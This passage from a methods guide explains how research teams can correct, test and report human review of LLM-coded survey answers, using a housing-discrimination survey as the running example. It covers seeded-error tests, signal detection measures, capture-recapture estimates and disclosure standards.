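The correction is for totals, averages and comparisons. A team that wants quotations or a first impression of the data doesn't need it. It also doesn't help a team that needs the right code for each person, for instance to offer legal advice to tenants who report discrimination. In that case, people have to read the answers.

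Theory and experiment seem to conflict on corrected estimates. With a well-chosen weight, a corrected estimate should never be less precise than one based on the human labels alone, at least in large samples. Yet Baumann and colleagues found that 1,000 human labels without any model gave the best balance of errors on average, with a combined risk of about 20%.

The small size of their datasets may be part of the explanation. None had more than about 10,000 texts after sampling, and the human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset. When people have already read most of the texts, the model's labels add little information. The methods also have to estimate the weight, and sometimes the pattern of errors, from the same few human labels, which is hard when a category is rare. The gains that Egami and colleagues measured also almost disappeared when the model was poor.

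Human labels alone are therefore the better choice when they cover much of the data, when the model applies the code badly, or when the sample is already large enough for the precision the team needs. They are also easier to explain. But a small sample produces few false findings partly because it produces few findings of any kind. In 100 random housing answers, about five would report discrimination, so the team would rarely claim a difference between tenants born in the country and those born abroad, whether or not there was one.

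Correction makes sense when there are far more texts than people can read and the model is reasonably good, as in the housing survey. The team should decide beforehand whether the corrected or the human-only estimate will be its main result, since otherwise it could pick whichever it prefers.

Baumann and colleagues suggest that researchers who mainly worry about missing an effect, for instance in a replication, could use the uncorrected mixture. That seems risky when the mixture's false-positive rate is at least 30%. A positive result from the mixture can help researchers decide where to collect more human labels, but it is weak evidence that the effect exists.

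Egami and colleagues assume that all the texts are available when the researchers draw the sample. If new housing answers arrive every week, the team has to keep sampling them, because last month's errors may not represent this month's. Their 2023 method also works only when the code is the outcome of a regression. If the team wants to know whether people who report discrimination take longer to find a flat, the code is an explanatory variable, and the team needs a different version of the correction.

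The correction is harder to make in multilingual projects. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, points out that these projects often use LLMs because they lack human coders, but the correction needs those coders. He suggests sampling so that culturally distinctive categories are well represented. Suppose 500 housing answers are in Spanish and the model leaves 480 of them unflagged. If a Spanish speaker checked one in 16 of the unflagged answers, she would read only 30, too few to show whether the model misses more cases in Spanish. If she reads 240, each missed case she finds counts for two instead of 16, and the formula combines her results with the rest.

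### When the human labels are wrong

The correction estimates the total that the reviewers would have reached if they had read all 10,000 answers, so it replaces the model's errors with theirs. If they overlook four of the 12 missed cases in their sample, the corrected share is 4.28% instead of 4.92%. The opposite mistake matters just as much. If they wrongly see discrimination in six of the 600 unflagged answers, the correction adds 96 reports that don't exist, and the estimate rises by almost one percentage point. The margin of 1.1 points doesn't include these mistakes, because it only accounts for chance in which answers were sampled.

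The sample has to be labelled blind, because reviewers who have seen the model's codes tend to accept them, which pulls the corrected figure back towards the model's own. A second blind coder is also worth the time here, about five hours to reread the 600 unflagged answers. Rechecking only the 12 that the first reviewer coded as discrimination would be quicker, but it could only lower the estimate, because it would not find any cases she had missed.

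Egami et al. and Gligorić et al. both list errors in the human labels as a limitation of their methods, and *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) focuses on this problem. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes treating every human label as a noisy measurement of a true label that nobody observes, much as social scientists treat survey answers.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a method that uses at least three imperfect labels for each text, from people, models or both, instead of a set of correct labels. This could help a project that has no trustworthy coders, but any such method must make an assumption about how the labels' errors are related. If three models all miss discrimination that tenants don't name, their agreement looks like evidence that there was none.

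Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting bounds to allow for texts that have no single right label and that reasonable coders would label differently. The housing team could do a simple version of this with its "unclear" code. Suppose the reviewers can't decide on three of the 600 unflagged answers, in addition to the 12 missed cases. These three represent 48 answers. Counting all 48 as no gives a share of 4.9%, and counting them all as yes gives 5.4%. The team can publish both figures, each with its margin of error.

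## Measuring whether the review works, and reporting it

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the housing model's codes and correct 18. The log shows 18 corrections whether the model made 20 errors and the reviewers missed 2, or it made 60 and they missed 42.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have agreed with a good system or accepted whatever it recommended. A high number of corrections is just as ambiguous, because reviewers can change codes that were right.

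Inattention is a realistic explanation. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted how closely they checked an AI system's work to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." A housing reviewer may well become inattentive too by her three hundredth answer about damp.

Four measures tell a team more than the number of corrections:

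- The detection rate is the share of the errors put before reviewers that they catch.
- The rate of wrongful overrides is the share of correct codes that reviewers change to wrong ones.
- Time per item is how long reviewers spend on each answer.
- The change in the final results is how far the review moves the published figures, overall and for each group.

Time per item helps explain a low detection rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs that contained planted errors. It caught 32% of the errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, 48% with three look-ups and all of them with nine. The experiment didn't test people, but a reviewer who spends six seconds on an answer that takes half a minute to read can't have checked it properly. A long review time is less conclusive. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* stressed that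 even a long interaction with an AI system could be mindless.

### The seeded-error test

To calculate a detection rate, the team has to know where the errors are, so it can place known errors, called seeded errors, among the outputs. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used this method to test an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers. The researchers could estimate the system's precision by checking what it had flagged in 60 papers, but to estimate its recall, they had to insert 90 mistakes into 15 papers.

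The housing team has already labelled 1,400 answers for its development and test sets and for correcting its results. A coordinator gives 1,000 of them to reviewers who haven't seen them before, showing the right code for 950 and a wrong code for 50. The team has to settle the labels first, because otherwise a reviewer who changes one of the 950 may be correcting a real error.

The reviewers catch 35 of the 50 seeded errors, a detection rate of 70% (95% confidence interval 56% to 81%). They also wrongly change 19 of the 950 correct codes, or 2%. At half a minute per answer, the test takes a little over eight hours of reading. With 200 seeded errors among 4,000 answers, the interval would shrink to between 63% and 76%, but the reading would take 33 hours.

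The team should also calculate the detection rate for each kind of error. Suppose reviewers caught 22 of 25 seeded false flags (88%) but only 13 of 25 seeded missed cases (52%). If people had missed errors at the same rates in the correction sample, the corrected share of discrimination would have been about 4.1% instead of 4.9%, and the model's own 4% would have seemed almost right.

Wrongful overrides can distort the estimate even more. Each unflagged answer in the correction sample counts for 16, so a wrongful override rate of 2% there would add about 1.9 percentage points to the corrected share. An adjudicator sees these changes and can reject them, but she can't restore a missed case that nobody noticed. The team should therefore measure both rates for the individual reviewers and again after adjudication.

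### Sharp reviewers and suspicious ones

A second reviewer takes the same test. She catches 45 of the 50 seeded errors but wrongly changes 95 of the 950 correct codes. The first review reduced the number of wrong codes from 50 to 34 (15 that reviewers missed and 19 that they added), while hers increased it to 100, even though her detection rate was higher (90% compared with 70%).

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, explains the difference. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to look for different patterns of error behind similar overall performance. Its main measure, d-prime, describes how well someone distinguishes wrong codes from right ones:

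$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the rate of wrongful overrides. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For the first review, $z(0.70)$ is 0.52 and $z(0.02)$ is −2.05, so d-prime is about 2.6. A reviewer who changed right and wrong codes at the same rate would score zero.

The suspicious reviewer also scores about 2.6, since $z(0.90)$ is 1.28 and $z(0.10)$ is −1.28. She is no better at recognising errors, but needs less evidence before she changes a code. A second measure, the criterion, captures this:

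$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested LLMs as overseers, defines d-prime as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion as where the overseer draws the line between them. D-prime is about 0.8 for the first review and zero for hers.

If d-prime is low, reviewers may need more training, more time or the original recording. If d-prime is good but reviewers change too much or too little, clearer instructions about which mistakes matter most may be enough. However, d-prime depends on how obvious the seeded errors are, so a team can compare reviewers only if they took the same test. The formula also assumes that right and wrong codes vary equally in how suspicious they look, and it has no finite value when either rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

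### Making seeded errors realistic and removing them

Many recent seeded-error tests use AI systems as the reviewers, but Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested people in *EduPanel*. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, from 1 to 5. They then saw the scores and reasons of an AI judge built on Gemini 3 Flash, and stated how far they agreed with each score. The researchers had changed up to three of the AI's scores per video, each by at least two points. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that the researchers had planted errors. The researchers dropped eight of the 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video.

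The experts disagreed with 44% of the remaining planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores, which gives a d-prime of about 1.1. They noticed 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. Since 92% of the AI's real scores were within one point of the reference, the planted errors were larger than most of its real errors, so the experts would probably notice fewer than 44% of its ordinary mistakes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), nearly all the AI systems likewise caught more of the errors inserted into scientific papers when the errors were more blatant.

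The housing team can avoid this problem by reusing errors its model made, starting with the 50 false flags and 12 missed cases from its correction sample. For more missed cases, the coordinator can look for true reports that resemble the 12, such as answers that compare the tenant's treatment with a colleague's, and show them coded as "no discrimination". If the review screen normally shows the model's reason for a code, the seeded code needs a reason too, and the model can write it on request. Seeded errors should be about as rare as real ones, since people may overlook rare errors more often. Even then, the measured detection rate is probably too high, because the seeds can't include errors that nobody has found.

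The EDPS describes a similar method in airport security, where software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. Immediate feedback is useful for training, but in a test the feedback should come after the batch is finished, because each message reminds the reviewer of the test. In fairness, the team should tell reviewers beforehand that it sometimes plants errors. Knowing this may make them more careful, which does no harm if the team runs such tests throughout the project.

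The coordinator should place the seeded errors in a copy of the data and keep a list of the respondent numbers with the right and wrong codes. After the test, a script restores the right codes and compares the result with the original file. Any remaining difference should match an entry in the record of overrides. Comparing only the totals isn't enough, because seeded missed cases and seeded false flags can cancel out.

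### What two reviewers tell about the errors neither found

Seeded errors measure how well the reviewers catch errors. To estimate how many real errors are left, the team can have two people read the same outputs independently and compare what they find. If one finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, with 18 in common, they have found 36 different errors in total.

The second reviewer caught 18 of the first reviewer's 30 errors, or 60%. If she catches 60% of all errors, her 24 imply a total of 40. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, attributes this argument to the mathematician George Pólya. If the reviewers catch shares $p$ and $q$ of $N$ errors, independently of each other, they find about $a = pN$ and $b = qN$ errors, of which about $c = pqN$ are the same. Therefore

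$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c} = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

and about four errors remain unseen.

Biologists use the same method to count fish and birds, and *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) applies it to literature reviews. In one review, two people searching the same papers found 177 and 265 relevant ones, with 171 in common, which implied that both had missed about four more. The paper also gives a more careful formula, which puts the number of unseen housing errors at about five, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so there could easily be one or ten.

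The estimate also assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose there are 60 errors. In 40 of them, the tenant names the discrimination, and the reviewers find 30 and 24 of these, with 18 in common. In the other 20, the tenant only implies it, and neither reviewer notices. The counts are the same as before, so the formula still gives 40 errors with four unseen, when 24 are actually unseen. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails most dramatically in this situation, and regard the estimate as a lower bound when some items are harder to find.

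Such shared blind spots occur in practice. One video in the study by Dong and colleagues placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so any two of them would have missed the error. AI reviewers share blind spots too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. For each of the seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake.

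The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on false flags and the other on missed cases, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they overlook hardly any. Wrongful overrides also raise the estimate when the team counts them as errors found, so an adjudicator should confirm each override before the team counts it. To look for a shared blind spot, the team could seed errors of the kind it suspects both reviewers miss, or ask someone with a different background to read part of the sample. For the housing survey, this might be someone with a foreign name who has looked for a flat.

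### Comparing the system, people and both together

To judge whether the whole arrangement is worth the resources it uses, the team needs more than a detection rate. It has to compare the model alone, people alone and both together on the same answers. The combination won't necessarily do best, since the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

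When reviewers code each answer before seeing the model's code, the session already produces the data needed to measure whether the review works, because the software keeps their first code. Suppose the team tries this on 400 answers with settled labels, and 100 of those answers report discrimination.

| | Missed cases | False flags | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 40 | 3 | None |
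| People alone (first codes) | 25 | 9 | 3 h 20 min |
| Both together (codes after the second look) | 21 | 5 | 4 h 30 min |

The second look reduced the number of errors from 34 to 26. It corrected ten of the reviewers' codes and introduced errors in two others. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The model and the reviewers also missed the same 20 true reports, which a second look at their disagreements can't recover. Whether eight fewer errors justify another 70 minutes of work depends on what the codes are for.

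In a comparison of this kind by Dong and colleagues, experts' scores were off by an average of 0.87 points when they rated blind and 0.73 after they had seen the AI's scores. One researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which may have favoured the AI. When the reference came only from the experts' blind scores, the gain fell from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10. Part of the gain may also have come from rating the videos twice, since no group rated them a second time without the AI. The housing team can avoid both problems by having other people set the reference labels blind and by asking for a second look at some answers without showing the model's code.

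The experts changed only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people can recognise a problem without acting on it, but an expert who rejected a wrong AI score had no reason to change her own. A more telling figure is the number of ratings that moved towards the planted error and away from the reference, which was about 11 of 312 by the published percentages. An unnoticed error may therefore do little harm if people have recorded their own judgement first.

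### What to report and who answers for it

The AAPOR task force proposes two levels of disclosure. The required level applies when AI interviews people, stands in for respondents or analyses data (including cleaning and coding). Researchers must then state which tasks the AI performed, briefly describe its role, and say whether people validated or oversaw its work, for which tasks and how. They must also report how many humans answered the survey and identify any synthetic responses. In May 2026, these rules were a proposed revision to the association's code and awaited a vote by its members.

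The enhanced level is for studies that others should be able to reproduce or audit. It covers the following:

- the model's name and version, how the team accessed it and when, and why it chose that model
- prompts, system-wide instructions, settings and code
- any fine-tuning, and any documents the model could retrieve
- whether the model kept earlier exchanges in memory
- known biases

Rothschild and colleagues urge journals to require these items for publication. They also advise researchers to consider them throughout the project, because some are hard to reconstruct afterwards. A team that uses a commercial platform may not know the model version, in which case it should say so.

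The rules cover how people checked the AI but not how well the check worked. In one of the task force's model statements, people fully reviewed about 10% of the interviews, chosen at random, and corrected the codes where necessary. The statement doesn't include the number of errors they found or an estimate of how many they missed. A team whose reviewers overlooked most errors could truthfully publish the same statement. The housing team should therefore also report its detection rate, its rate of wrongful overrides and the change in its main figure.

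The task force doesn't generally require disclosure when AI helps to write the report, because readers can examine the result themselves. This reasoning is less convincing for qualitative findings, because someone who reads "Tenants are turned away because of their accents" can't see whether the answers support it. If an AI system drafted the themes or chose the quotations, the team should say so and state who compared them with the data.

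The EDPS document, a TechDispatch published in September 2025, concerns automated decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit or a loan. It doesn't cover research coding or offer a legal interpretation. Its four conditions for effective oversight, which it takes from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), are still useful for judging a review:

- **Means to intervene.** A housing reviewer needs a way to change a code and to mark an answer as unclear.
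- **Relevant information.** She needs the full answer in its original language, the codebook and, if there is one, the recording.
- **Agency.** She must be free to disagree with the model. Polish employment advisers could in theory override a system that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.
- **Fitting intentions.** She has to want to find errors. Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which claimed back supposed overpayments of welfare, had targets for the number of debt notices, and many processed the notices without a proper review. Paying housing reviewers per answer would create a similar incentive.

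The EDPS also warns against making the person at the end of the process a scapegoat. If a reviewer misses half of the seeded errors, the team should first check whether she had too many items to review, the rule was unclear or the original text was hidden from her. She is responsible for following the procedure honestly, but the lead researcher decided how much time and information she got and should answer for the published figure.

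### When to test again and when to hold a finding back

Rothschild and colleagues treat a system's reliability as something to keep checking rather than establish once. The team should decide at the start which changes require a new test.

| What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model version, including an automatic update | Run both versions on the same labelled answers and read every answer whose code changes |
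| Prompt, settings or a rule in the codebook | Test on labelled answers that nobody used to make the change, after updating the labels if the rule is new |
| Language | Have speakers of the language make new reference labels, and seed errors in that language |
| Population, such as homeowners instead of tenants | Label a new random sample and recalculate recall and precision |
| Reviewers or the review screen | Repeat the seeded-error test |

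Comparing two model versions by their scores alone can mislead. If each finds nine of 15 reports of discrimination, they may have found different ones, so someone should read the answers that the two versions code differently.

The team should also write down before the test which results would stop a release. For the housing survey, any of these would be a good reason to hold back the figure for discrimination:

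1. Reviewers catch too few of the seeded missed cases for the team to be confident that they catch at least half.
2. The main conclusion depends on which of the two blind coders supplied the labels, or on which of two reasonable prompts the team used.
3. Codes are attached to the wrong respondents, or seeded errors are still in the data.

The first rule needs an exact threshold. The reviewers who caught 13 of 25 seeded missed cases have a detection rate of 52%, but the interval runs from 33% to 70%. If the team wants the lower end of the interval to be above 50%, reviewers have to catch at least 18 of 25. These reviewers caught too few, so the team holds the figure back.

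The team can still publish findings that don't depend on the failed check, such as the share of answers that mention rent, if those passed their own tests. For discrimination, it has to find out why reviewers miss implied cases, change the training or the procedure, and have people read the correction sample again. Then it runs a new test with new seeded errors. Repeating the test without changing anything isn't enough, because reviewers with a 40% chance of passing each attempt have a 78% chance of passing at least one of three. If the problem persists, the team should leave the figure out or publish it with a clear statement that the review failed. Someone who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline should have the authority to enforce this.

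### A disclosure for the housing survey

Suppose the team retrains its reviewers, has two people code the correction sample blind, and passes a new test in which reviewers catch 42 of 50 seeded errors, including 20 of 25 missed cases. The note in its report could read as follows.

> Ten thousand people answered an open-ended question about looking for a home. An AI system transcribed and translated voice messages and coded every answer for whether it reported discrimination. It did not generate any answers. The appendix gives its name, version, dates of use, prompts and settings. The system flagged 400 answers (4.0%). Two people who could not see its codes read a random 200 of these and a random 600 of the others, and a third person settled their disagreements. After correcting for the errors they found, we estimate that 4.9% of answers report discrimination (95% interval 3.9% to 6.0%). The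 interval does not account for the readers' mistakes. In a separate test on 300 random answers, the system found nine of the 15 reports of discrimination and wrongly flagged three other answers. We also tested our reviewers with 1,000 codes, 50 of them deliberately wrong. They caught 42 of the 50 and wrongly changed 12 of the 950 correct codes. They had failed an earlier test, so we retrained them and repeated the reading. The lead researcher approved the release and is responsible for the findings.
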